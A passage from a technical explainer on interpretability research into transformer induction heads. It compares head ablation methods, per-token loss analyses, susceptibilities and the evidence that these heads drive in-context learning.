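3. Run it again. Save the new output of each head, but add the output saved in the previous run. Those outputs came from a stream containing only the token embeddings, so the logits now contain orders zero and one. Record the loss.
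4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets in paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the terms of one order. In a two-layer model, the fourth run includes every path, so its loss equals that of the intact model. The drops therefore add up to the total improvement over the direct path, because each is measured from the previous run's loss. The effects of single heads don't necessarily add up to the total. The size of each drop still depends on the sequence in which the method adds the terms, which is always from shorter paths to longer ones.

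Elhage and colleagues found that second-order terms had a fairly small effect in the two-layer model they studied. This supports the additivity argument for that model, because T₁₂ is the term that separate removals count twice. They then split the first-order terms by layer and concluded that the second layer's heads deserved most attention. The support for additivity may not extend to large models. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has about 1.2 million pairs of heads in different layers, and Elhage and colleagues speculate that such pairs matter more in larger models.

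Removing an order takes away all paths of a given length, whichever heads they use, so it can't identify which heads are important. Removing a head takes away only the paths that pass through it, including paths of different lengths. When attention patterns are frozen, neither method measures what a head contributes by influencing where other heads attend. The previous-token head contributes in this way, so a small effect from removing second-order terms is not evidence that heads rarely work together.

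### The cost of ablating every head

Each ablation needs its own run over all the texts. Olsson and colleagues made more than 50,000 ablations, at many points during training, on models with at most six layers and 12 heads per layer. These measurements took by far the most computation of any they made, although the work split into many small jobs that each fit on a single graphics processor. They ran no ablations on their larger models.

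The estimated compute needed to ablate each head separately grows as about N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because the compute for one run grows in proportion to N and the number of heads grows as about N^0.33. By this formula, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much compute to ablate.

The exponent for the number of heads fits models that get deeper and wider but keep the same number of heads per layer. The larger models in the same paper also have more heads per layer. The smallest model has 13 million parameters and 32 heads, and the largest has 13 billion parameters and 1,600 heads. The largest therefore needs 50 times as many ablations, each taking about 1,000 times as much compute, for a total of about 50,000 times as much. Between these two models, total compute grows as roughly N^1.6.

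For the largest model, one run per head over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens requires processing about 8 billion tokens at a single point in training, compared with about 10 billion tokens for the small models' entire training. Removing a head in layer 30 leaves layers 1 to 29 unchanged, so an analyst can save computation by storing the residual stream from the intact run and starting from layer 30. Pattern-preserving ablation needs only one first pass per text for all the heads, if there is room to store the attention patterns.

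Removing heads in groups saves much more compute. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* ranks the 576 heads in each of its 3-billion-parameter models by a score such as prefix matching, then removes the top 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9%, 15% and 20%. This takes seven runs for each ranking instead of 576. The results then apply to the group rather than to individual heads, and a head that matters but ranks low may never be removed.

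## What did the first large set of head ablations find?

Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn from a set of small models, at many points in training. They also measured much larger models, but without removing anything. The causal evidence therefore comes from the small models, and the case for the large models depends on how closely their other measurements resemble those of the small models.

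### The models and measurements

The study covers 34 transformers, most of which belong to two groups:

| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| MLPs | In half of the models | In all models |
| Heads per model | 12 to 72 | 32 to 1,600 |
| Saved checkpoints | 200, at equal intervals | 14 or 15, at doubling intervals |
| Head ablations | Yes | None |

The rest are small models trained only on books and a few models with an altered architecture that makes induction heads easier to form. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. The agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence than 34 independent experiments would be.

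The researchers recorded the losses on the same 10,000 texts at every checkpoint. The six attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so removing each head once at each of 200 checkpoints already takes 50,400 ablations.

The researchers identified induction heads separately from the ablations, using two scores. They measured prefix matching on a string of 25 random tokens repeated four times. For copying, they converted each head's output directly into logits and measured how much of the increase went to the token the head attended to. Neither score uses the loss on real text, so finding that heads with high scores lower that loss isn't circular.

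### The phase change

Early in training, the token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rises to about 0.4 nats and stays there. Induction heads form in the same period, with the prefix-matching scores of a few heads rising abruptly. One-layer models show neither change. Olsson and colleagues call this short period the *phase change*, by analogy with melting ice.

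The change is large enough to be visible in the average training loss. A loss curve normally flattens, but here it briefly becomes steeper, for the only time in training. When the losses on individual tokens are summarised by their principal components, the path they follow over training also changes direction at this point.

According to the paper, over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change. From the rounded figures above, we can conclude only that the share is at least about 63%, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 is 0.25 out of 0.4. As Olsson and colleagues note, it would be naive to credit the whole rise to induction heads just because they appear at the same time.

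The timing of the phase change is uncertain, because the paper gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in general but 1 to 3 billion for the small models. This affects how well we can rule out the training schedule as a cause. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens, well after the change in the small models. But they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' range. They found no sign that a scheduled change set off the phase change, though this warm-up could still have affected its timing.

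Later work shows that the timing depends heavily on how a model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences per weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

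N ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size to the formula didn't improve it significantly. This helps explain why small and large models in the Olsson study changed at roughly the same time, since they had the same context size and, at that stage, similar numbers of tokens per update.

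However, the formula doesn't reproduce the timing in the Olsson study. The small models there took in about a million tokens per update (128 sequences of 8,192 tokens), for which the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported range. Part of the gap may come from the long warm-up, and part may arise because the formula predicts when prefix matching first rises, not when the whole change occurs. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked induction heads but not the token-loss difference, so their experiments show when the heads form but don't test whether the token-loss difference always rises with them.

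### What happened when heads were removed

From the start of the phase change to the end of training, almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing an induction head lowered the difference, while removing most other heads raised it. Olsson and colleagues don't give a percentage for "almost all", which is probably wise because the effects of separate ablations need not add up to the total.

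Such ablations are easiest to interpret in this setting, because there are no MLPs and the induction heads are in the last layer. There is also no obvious rival explanation. The only other candidates Olsson and colleagues consider for two-layer models are simple copying heads, which raise the probability of whatever token they attend to without looking for an earlier match. But one-layer models also have copying heads, and their token-loss difference stays small.

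However, these are pattern-preserving ablations, so they leave out most of what previous-token heads contribute.

The small models with MLPs gave similar results overall, with some exceptions. In the four-layer model, the effects of removing individual heads stood out much less than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head raised the token-loss difference, the opposite of what happened when the others were removed. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained. The second could mean either that the head made late predictions worse or that it helped early ones more than late ones.

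They conclude that induction heads clearly increase the token-loss difference in models with MLPs. They treat the evidence that these heads account for most of the difference as only suggestive, because heads can interact through the MLPs.

Yin and Steinhardt describe the original evidence as coming from attention-only models with one to three layers. Olsson and colleagues in fact ablated models with up to six layers, both with and without MLPs. But they ablated no full-scale model, which remains the main limitation of their evidence.

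Induction heads also form at a different depth in large models. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most form before the halfway point. The output of a typical induction head in the 40-layer model passes through at least 20 more layers, any of which can use it, change it or partly cancel it. This makes it risky to extend the attention-only result to large models, even if their induction heads do the same thing. In a later and larger comparison, at the 3-billion-parameter scale, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that removing induction heads raised late-token loss more in looped models, and in models grown by duplicating layers during training, than in a standard model.

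### How the paper grades its evidence

Olsson and colleagues separate the claim that induction heads contribute *some* of the in-context learning from the claim that they contribute *most* of it. By in-context learning they mean falling loss along a text; whether the same heads matter for few-shot learning is a separate dispute. They grade the strongest evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
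|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

These grades summarise six arguments, which are based on the ablations, the coincidence in time, the models with altered architecture, examples of induction heads doing more than literal copying, an account of how the heads work, and the similarity between small and large models.

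For full-scale models, the paper leaves the ablation entry blank and grades the altered architecture as weak evidence. It describes the examples as showing plausibility and the similarity to small models as an analogy. The "medium" grade for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning therefore rests on the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning rises. That grade seems generous. Two things that appear together in many models are probably connected, but their timing is very little evidence of whether induction heads produce 30% or 80% of the rise.

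The examples make a broad role for induction heads more believable. Olsson and colleagues found three heads in their 40-layer model that pass the tests on random tokens and also do something recognisable on other text. One copies repeated phrases, and one attends to the matching words when a sentence appears in English, French and German. The third responds to an artificial classification task in which each line contains two words and a number that depends on their categories: a month and an animal give 0, a month and a fruit give 1, a colour and an animal give 2, and a colour and a fruit give 3. When the model has to predict the number, this head gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same pair of categories, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the earlier lines.

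This is much more than literal repetition. But attention to the right lines doesn't show how much the prediction depends on the head, and Olsson and colleagues did not remove these heads to measure that. The translation head also shows why attention alone is weak evidence, since its prefix-matching score is 0.85 but its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. They guess that later layers have to process its output before it helps, which is reasonable but untested.

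### What else could explain the results?

The full-scale models' checkpoints are too far apart to show that the two changes coincide. The ones nearest the phase change are at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, and for most of these models the next is at 8.6 billion. If induction heads formed a billion tokens before the token-loss difference rose, both changes could still fall between the same two checkpoints. The small models have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so the coincidence is much more convincing there.

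Induction heads and the rise in the token-loss difference could also have a common cause. An induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, and the phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers at all. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and other combinations could account for part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have many more heads and so more possible combinations.

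Ablation is a good way to test whether other mechanisms that formed at the same time contributed much of the improvement. If they did, a substantial part of it should remain after the induction heads are removed. In the small attention-only models, the results suggest that little does. We don't have the corresponding result for the full-scale models, so a common cause is still a serious possibility there.

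The mechanisms behind in-context learning could change after the phase change while the token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the time of the phase change than for the end of training. Their ablations cover the end of training in the small models, but those models trained on only about 10 billion tokens. In the large models, the phase change is over after perhaps 1–2% of training, which leaves far more time for other mechanisms to develop.

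Some evidence suggests that heads do change roles, even in very small models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) follows the heads of a two-layer attention-only model through training. Its main measure estimates how complex a head is from how much the loss rises when the head's weights change slightly. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads.

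Wang and colleagues found that the two induction heads began to contribute to in-context learning at different times, and that one of them came to specialise in patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in computer code. Some heads that ended up as previous-token or induction heads had earlier helped to predict common phrases. This is consistent with the finding that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference in such models, but it means that the difference can conceal a good deal of change in what each head does.

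### Do induction heads work as described?

The paper includes comments from two outside researchers who looked for the same heads. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he repeated a paragraph, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This suggests the heads aren't unique to one company's models, but Lieberum didn't measure how much they lower the loss.

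Adam Scherlis tested the mechanism more directly by replacing attention patterns with idealised ones. This recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head. Including longer matches recovered another 10% for the induction head. His group also found that this head sometimes copied more loosely, between tokens with similar meanings.

A later post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes a stricter test in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The experimenters selected tokens after which induction is often useful and measured how well the model predicted the next token. They then gave the two induction heads input from an unrelated text while the rest of the model received the original text. This raised the loss by 0.053 nats, from 0.160 to 0.213.

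Next, they restored only the inputs that the textbook description says an induction head needs. The queries and values could depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys only on the previous token, through the previous-token head. They tested each restriction separately and then all three together, and went on to relax the restrictions. The figures show how much of the 0.053 nats each version recovered:

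| What the induction heads could use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook inputs only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

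In every row, the figure for all three restrictions together is close to the product of the other three figures. Inaccuracies in the queries, keys and values therefore compound, so a description that looks fairly good for each part can fail badly as a whole.

Induction may account for more than 35% of the effect. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which predictably changes how that token is represented. The induction heads probably learned to use the changed version, so they work poorly when the experiment supplies only the original one. Allowing for this raises the figure from 35% to 62% without adding any new rule for what to copy. Scherlis replaced the attention pattern directly, so his test didn't depend on the head computing its attention from incomplete input, which may be why his simple rule did better.

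Allowing the heads to use the last three tokens raises the figure from 62% to 76%, which fits his finding that longer matches matter. After "Mrs Durs", an induction head can attend to an earlier place where both parts occurred together, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

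## What do losses on individual tokens add to averages?

An average loss can stay the same while the losses on individual tokens change a lot, because lower loss on one token can cancel higher loss on another. The position loss curve and the token-loss difference are both averages, so they can show that a head matters late in a text, but not which predictions depend on it. With per-token losses, an analyst can check whether a head affects the tokens that its supposed mechanism should affect.

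### The per-token loss vector

Olsson and colleagues picked one random position in each of their 10,000 texts and used the same positions for every model and checkpoint. This gives each checkpoint a list of 10,000 losses, called its per-token loss vector. Their average is a good estimate of the model's ordinary loss, but the list also shows which tokens the model predicts well or badly.

These vectors make it possible to compare networks by their behaviour. Two networks with completely different weights can make the same predictions, in which case their vectors are the same.

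Nobody can plot a point with 10,000 coordinates, so the next step is principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of points differs most. For the small models it works like this:

1. Put the vectors for all 200 checkpoints of all 12 models into one table, with 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns.
2. Subtract each column's average, so that only differences between checkpoints remain.
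3. Find the direction along which the rows vary most. A direction here is a set of 10,000 weights, one for each token. Then find the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation.
4. Use each checkpoint's position along these two directions as its coordinates on a flat plot, and join up the checkpoints of each model in order.

If training always lowered the losses on the same tokens in the same proportions, a model's path would be a straight line, no matter how fast the model learned. A bend means that those proportions have changed. In models with more than one layer, the path turns abruptly during the phase change.

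Principal component analysis often turns gradual change into a curve, so a bend alone is fairly weak evidence. The one-layer models are a useful comparison because they were trained on the same texts in the same order, and their paths don't have this turn. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the plot also leaves out any change outside its two directions.

### Two names in a Harry Potter novel

The bend doesn't show which tokens' losses changed. To get a sense of this, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on each token in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes involved repetition.

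The name "Dursleys" appears several times in the paragraph. The loss on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", fell sharply during the phase change. In the first "Mrs Potter", "Potter" became harder to predict, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley" and the model now gave that name a higher probability.

The rise in loss on "Potter" is more informative than the fall on "leys", because many kinds of progress, including knowing more names, would make "leys" easier to predict, but few would make "Potter" harder. An induction head should do both. The passage also counts against a simpler kind of copying, in which a head makes every recent word more likely. "The Potters" appears just before "Mrs Potter", so such a head should, if anything, have made "Potter" easier to predict.

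If the two losses had changed by equal amounts in opposite directions, their average wouldn't have changed. Averaging can also hide the effects of ablation. Removing an induction head should raise the loss on "leys" and lower it on "Potter", so the average effect understates how much the head affects the losses on individual tokens.

This is one paragraph from one book, and Olsson and colleagues describe it as an anecdote. They refer readers to a calculation that uses all 10,000 tokens for systematic evidence.

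### The before-and-after vector

This calculation tests whether removing a head reverses what happened during the phase change, token by token:

1. Take the model's per-token loss vector at the end of the phase change and subtract the one from the start. Negative entries are tokens that became easier.
2. Divide every entry by the length of this vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is the *before-and-after vector*, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction of the change.
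3. At any checkpoint, remove one head and subtract the intact model's vector from the new one. This gives the head's ablation effect on each token.
4. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This is their dot product.

Here is an example with three tokens and invented numbers:

| | Repeated name | New name after "Mrs" | Ordinary word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the phase change | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
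| Loss after it | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.67 |
| Change | −2.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| Before-and-after vector | −0.67 | +0.67 | −0.33 | – |
| Effect of removing head A | +1.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.10 |
| Effect of removing head B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |

The changes are −2, +2 and −1, so the length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives the fourth row. The dot product for head A is

(−0.67 × 1.2) + (0.67 × −0.9) + (−0.33 × 0) = −1.4

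For head B it is −0.03. Removing either head raises the average loss by 0.1 nats, so the averages alone can't distinguish them. But removing head A makes the repeated name harder to predict again and the new name easier, the reverse of the phase change, while removing head B makes every prediction slightly worse.

A negative product therefore means that removing the head partly undoes the phase change, and a positive one means that removing it pushes the losses further in the same direction as the change. The whole change has length 3, and removing head A moves the losses back by 1.4, which is about 47% of the change.

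The product also depends on the size of the ablation effects, so a very important head could have a fairly large product even if most of its effects were unrelated to the phase change. Dividing by the length of the head's own vector corrects for this. The result is −0.93 for head A and −0.19 for head B, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

Induction heads had negative products in the small models that Olsson and colleagues ablated. This result draws on tokens from throughout the texts, not only positions 50 and 500, and it supports the ablation results for the token-loss difference. The two tests aren't fully independent, though, because the researchers decided where the phase change began and ended by how fast the token-loss difference was changing.

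A head can have a negative product without doing induction. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that develops in the second half of training has an effect similar to reversing the phase change, although it is not an induction head. Olsson and colleagues don't explain why. The before-and-after vector includes everything the model learned during those few billion tokens, so a head that later took over some other part of that learning could also have a negative product.

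### Sorting tokens by ablation effect

The before-and-after vector is useful when the analyst already has a change to compare a head with. Otherwise, a simpler approach is to sort tokens by how much removing the head raises their loss, then read those with the largest increases.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did something close to this with a head that moves one step along familiar sequences, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". They tested the head on about 65,000 predictions, covering every token in 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. To isolate the head's direct effect on each prediction, they used a version of ablation that replaces its output with its average output. They then kept the tokens whose loss rose and used fixed rules to sort them by type of behaviour.

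Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the total loss that the head saved on these tokens. For instance, the head helped the model to continue "14- and" with "15". Another 28.7% fitted none of the rules. The remaining third came from acronyms, copying, and numbers or other items more than one step ahead in a sequence. The acronyms were a surprise because they have little to do with counting. For example, the head helped to predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

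So even when a head has a clear speciality, less than half of its benefit may come from that speciality. The same could easily be true of an induction head. A high prefix-matching score shows that the head can do induction, but not that induction accounts for most of the head's reduction in loss.

Gould and colleagues used random passages and included every token that the head helped with, so the 38.2% doesn't depend on a few attractive examples. But they left out the tokens that the head made harder to predict. For an induction head, this would keep "leys" and discard "Potter". The 38.2% is therefore a share of the head's gross benefit, and the share of the net benefit could be higher or lower.

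Two other choices probably favour the expected behaviour. The head had the highest succession score of any head in the model, Pythia-1.4B, so other succession heads may be less specialised. The rule for succession was also quite generous, because it counted a token if the right answer came next after any of the five tokens the head attended to most, even if the head had helped for some other reason.

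The experimenters selected tokens differently in the causal scrubbing test of induction heads, where the textbook description recovered 35% of the heads' effect. They began with a simple formula for induction, which starts from how often token B follows token A in general. The formula then adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of B for each earlier place in the text where B followed A, and subtracts β for each earlier place where something else followed A.

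Suppose that "Dursley" and "Potter" each follow "Mrs" 10% of the time in general, and that β is 1. After two uses of "Mrs Dursley", the formula gives "Dursley" a probability of 45% and "Potter" 1.5%. The loss falls from 2.3 to 0.8 nats if the next word is "Dursley", but rises to 4.2 if it is "Potter". The experimenters kept every token A after which the formula's average loss was at least a small margin lower than that of the general frequencies. They then tested the model on what came after those tokens.

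This selection seems fairer in one respect, because it depends only on the token before the prediction. If "Mrs" is on the list, the test includes "Potter" as well as "Dursley". But the list still favours places where induction usually helps. When the experimenters used all tokens, their descriptions recovered less of the effect. The 35% figure therefore probably overstates how well the textbook description explains these heads on ordinary text.

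An analyst could avoid most of these problems by choosing the rules on one set of texts, applying them unchanged to another, and reporting the tokens at both ends of the list. The largest effects among 65,000 tokens are nearly always striking, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits them afterwards.

### Sudden steps behind a smooth average

Averages can also hide when a model learns something. The phase change stands out because the average loss is otherwise smooth, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that most learning during the rest of training isn't gradual either. They followed the losses on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training data. The loss on a typical token stays high for a while, drops over a fairly short period,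 and then levels off.

They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

loss at step s ≈ final level + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(s − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is how sharp it is, and τ is the step at its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. The fitted curves can also describe a rise in loss, as happened for "Potter".

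Many sudden drops in loss can add up to a smooth curve. If the loss on each of 1,000 tokens falls by 2 nats in a single step, each at a different time, the average falls by only 0.002 nats at a time. Wang and colleagues found that the drops have similar shapes and that the number of tokens learned at each point in training declines roughly as a power law. From these two facts, they reconstructed the slope of the average loss quite closely. The same token's loss fell at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so the drops aren't just noise.

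They also used the learning times to give more weight to texts whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This suggests that the learning times, which fit the curves well, also reflect something real about training.

The losses on many individual tokens could therefore still be changing in steps after the phase change, even though the token-loss difference stays constant. The phase change also looks less exceptional, because sudden learning seems to be normal for a single token. The unusual part may be how many tokens change at once.

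A token's learning time doesn't identify the component responsible. An analyst could check whether the tokens that depend most on a head are also the ones whose losses dropped when that head formed. A match would be better evidence than the timing of two averages. However, the fitted curve describes only one main drop per token, so it may blur two stages of learning together, as when a model first learns that "Dursley" is a common name and later learns to copy it from the context.

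### Susceptibilities

A *susceptibility* measures how a component responds to a very small change, rather than one as drastic as removing a head. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) imagine making one continuation slightly more common in the data, such as "leys" after "The Durs". A head's susceptibility to that token is the rate at which this would change the head's typical excess loss, which is how much the overall loss tends to rise when the head's weights vary a little.

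Nobody has to change the data or retrain the model, because Baker and colleagues prove that the same quantity is a covariance. Leaving aside some details of the sampling, the estimate works as follows:

1. Start from the trained model and make many small random changes to one head's weights. The sampling favours changes that keep the overall loss low and the weights near their trained values.
2. For each changed version, record the overall loss L and the loss ℓ on the chosen token.
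3. Calculate how L and ℓ vary together across the versions:

susceptibility = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

A negative susceptibility means that when changes to the head make the model worse overall, they tend to make this token especially hard to predict. In this case, Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* the token. They interpret a positive value as *suppression*, meaning that the head makes the token harder to predict.

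The second interpretation needs care because the formula compares the token with the average token. Suppose L has a variance of 1 and its covariance with ℓ is 0.5. The susceptibility is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, even though damaging the head makes the token harder to predict. A positive value may therefore just mean that the token depends on the head less than the average token does.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters and eight heads in each layer. They measured every head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, legal opinions and emails. They applied principal component analysis to each layer's table of susceptibilities by token and head.

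The first component accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads in a layer respond in much the same way along it, and it mostly separates the starts of words from their ends. The second component accounts for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it divides the heads into two groups that earlier research had found by other means. One group is the induction circuit, with two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, and the other is all the remaining heads.

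The same component also divides the tokens, separating repeated pairs from word endings. A pair counts as repeated only if its second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general, which excludes common phrases. The component explains a small share of the variance, but the same division of heads appeared in four models trained from different random starting points, which would be very unlikely by chance.

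This supports the attribution because it connects the same heads to the same kind of token without removing anything. It also picks out the previous-token heads, which pattern-preserving ablation tends to miss. However, the researchers already knew which heads to look for. A component with 0.39% of the variance would be much harder to interpret in a model where nobody had found the circuit first.

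Later work suggests that susceptibilities can also reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked them as the same model trained. Repeated pairs moved away from other tokens as the induction circuit formed, and spaces and line breaks formed a separate group that researchers hadn't noticed in earlier studies of the model. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable clusters. Some of these separate different uses of the same token, such as a full stop inside a number and one at the end of a sentence. The tokens in these clusters also stayed grouped in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

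The method is expensive because each head needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter model costs about $5,000 for a single checkpoint.

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation effects for individual tokens, using two heads and two datasets, and found a very small correlation, although one might expect tokens with large ablation effects to have large susceptibilities too. Susceptibilities also had almost no correlation with the losses themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that susceptibility, the new measure, isn't redundant, which is fair, but it also means that neither susceptibilities nor ablation effects can simply replace the other.

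Part of the reason may be that ablating a head can greatly raise the loss on a token that small changes to the head barely affect. Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit of a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99. Lowering that contribution by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.001 nats, because the prediction is still nearly certain. Removing it lowers the probability to 0.20 and raises the loss by 1.6 nats. Random sampling error would also weaken the correlation, and Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation.

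In one passage of legal text, a head outside the induction circuit has clearly positive susceptibilities on repeated phrases, which Baker and colleagues would call suppression. If the head suppressed these phrases in the ordinary sense, by lowering their probability, removing it should reduce their loss, but removing it has no visible pattern of effects on them. The positive values may instead reflect the comparison with the average token, so the head could matter less for repeated phrases than for other text.

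## Does the method of ablation change the answer?

Susceptibilities and ablation effects barely match on individual tokens, so the way an experimenter disturbs a head matters. The kind of ablation can also change the result. Olsson and colleagues replaced a head's output with zeros, but other replacements can make the measured effect several times smaller.

### What can replace a head's output

Let a(x) be the head's output on a text x, at one position. The four main methods replace it as follows, while the rest of the model runs on x as usual:

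| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | How well does the model predict if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | average of a(x′) over many reference texts x′ | What if the head always writes its typical output? |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) for one random reference text x′ | What if the head writes what it would write on an unrelated text? |
| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from the head? |

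Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference between the first two by splitting the output into an average μ and a deviation d(x) that depends on the text:

a(x) = μ + d(x)

Zero ablation removes both the average and d(x), while mean ablation removes only d(x). The average contains no information about the particular text, but later layers were trained with it always present, so removing it can still do a lot of harm.

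An invented example shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. Suppose a head outputs a single number, 9 on half of all texts and 11 on the other half, and that a wrong number raises the loss by 0.01 nats times the square of the error. Zero ablation then raises the loss by 1.01 nats on average. Mean ablation always supplies 10, so it raises the loss by 0.01 nats. Resample ablation supplies the right number half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so it raises the loss by 0.02 nats on average.

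In this example the mean is also the best constant, but it may not be in a real network. If a head writes one vector for English and another for French, their mean may be a vector that later layers never received in training. Optimal ablation therefore requires a search for the best constant, usually by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to lower the loss.

### Lost information and misleading input

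Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the head normally supplies about the text. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement itself, which can make later layers respond as if the text were different, or give them conflicting signals that never occurred together in training.

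For example, suppose an experimenter resamples an induction head's output in a text about the Dursleys, replacing it with the head's output from another text. The head no longer helps to predict "leys" (deletion). It may also raise the probability of "Paris", because that was the right token to copy in the other text (spoofing). Spoofing raises the loss further, even though the substituted output is normal for this head.

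Li and Janson see a problem with ablation when later layers respond badly to the combination of values it creates. They consider the common description of the problem, unfamiliar or "out-of-distribution" input, too blunt, because the values inside a network depend so closely on each other that nearly any replacement creates a combination the model has never encountered.

Optimal ablation gives the smallest effect of the four methods. None of the replacements depends on x, so each is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The average loss from a random choice is an average of the losses from those constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. All four methods remove everything the head's output carried about the text, so any effect beyond that of optimal ablation must be spoofing.

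Li and Janson measured how large this excess is in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model:

| Method | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
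|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the zero-ablation effect was therefore spoofing. For mean ablation the figure was 67%.

The last column compares how the methods rank the components. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a near-copy of the prompt that has different names, so the replacement fits the rest of the sentence and removes little except the names. Li and Janson consider it probably the best of the earlier measures of deletion. Zero ablation's ranking matched counterfactual ablation's least closely. This is a bigger problem for attribution than an inflated effect, because researchers often use ablation to decide which heads matter most.

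These figures come from one small model and one kind of sentence, and counterfactual ablation is only an approximation. It is also hard to apply to ordinary text, because there is no obvious way to edit a Wikipedia paragraph so that it loses only what an induction head uses. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, while per-token loss compares predictions with the real next token. A head that makes "Potter" harder to predict therefore counts as important on their measure, even though removing it lowers the loss on that token.

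Spoofing seems to get worse when experimenters remove many components at once. For each method, Li and Janson searched for the best set of 1,000 connections between components to keep, and ablated the rest. With optimal ablation, the remaining difference from the intact model was 32% smaller than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation and 88% smaller than with resample ablation. Optimal ablation's advantage was even larger when they kept fewer connections. Studies that remove up to 20% of a model's heads are probably exposed to the same problem.

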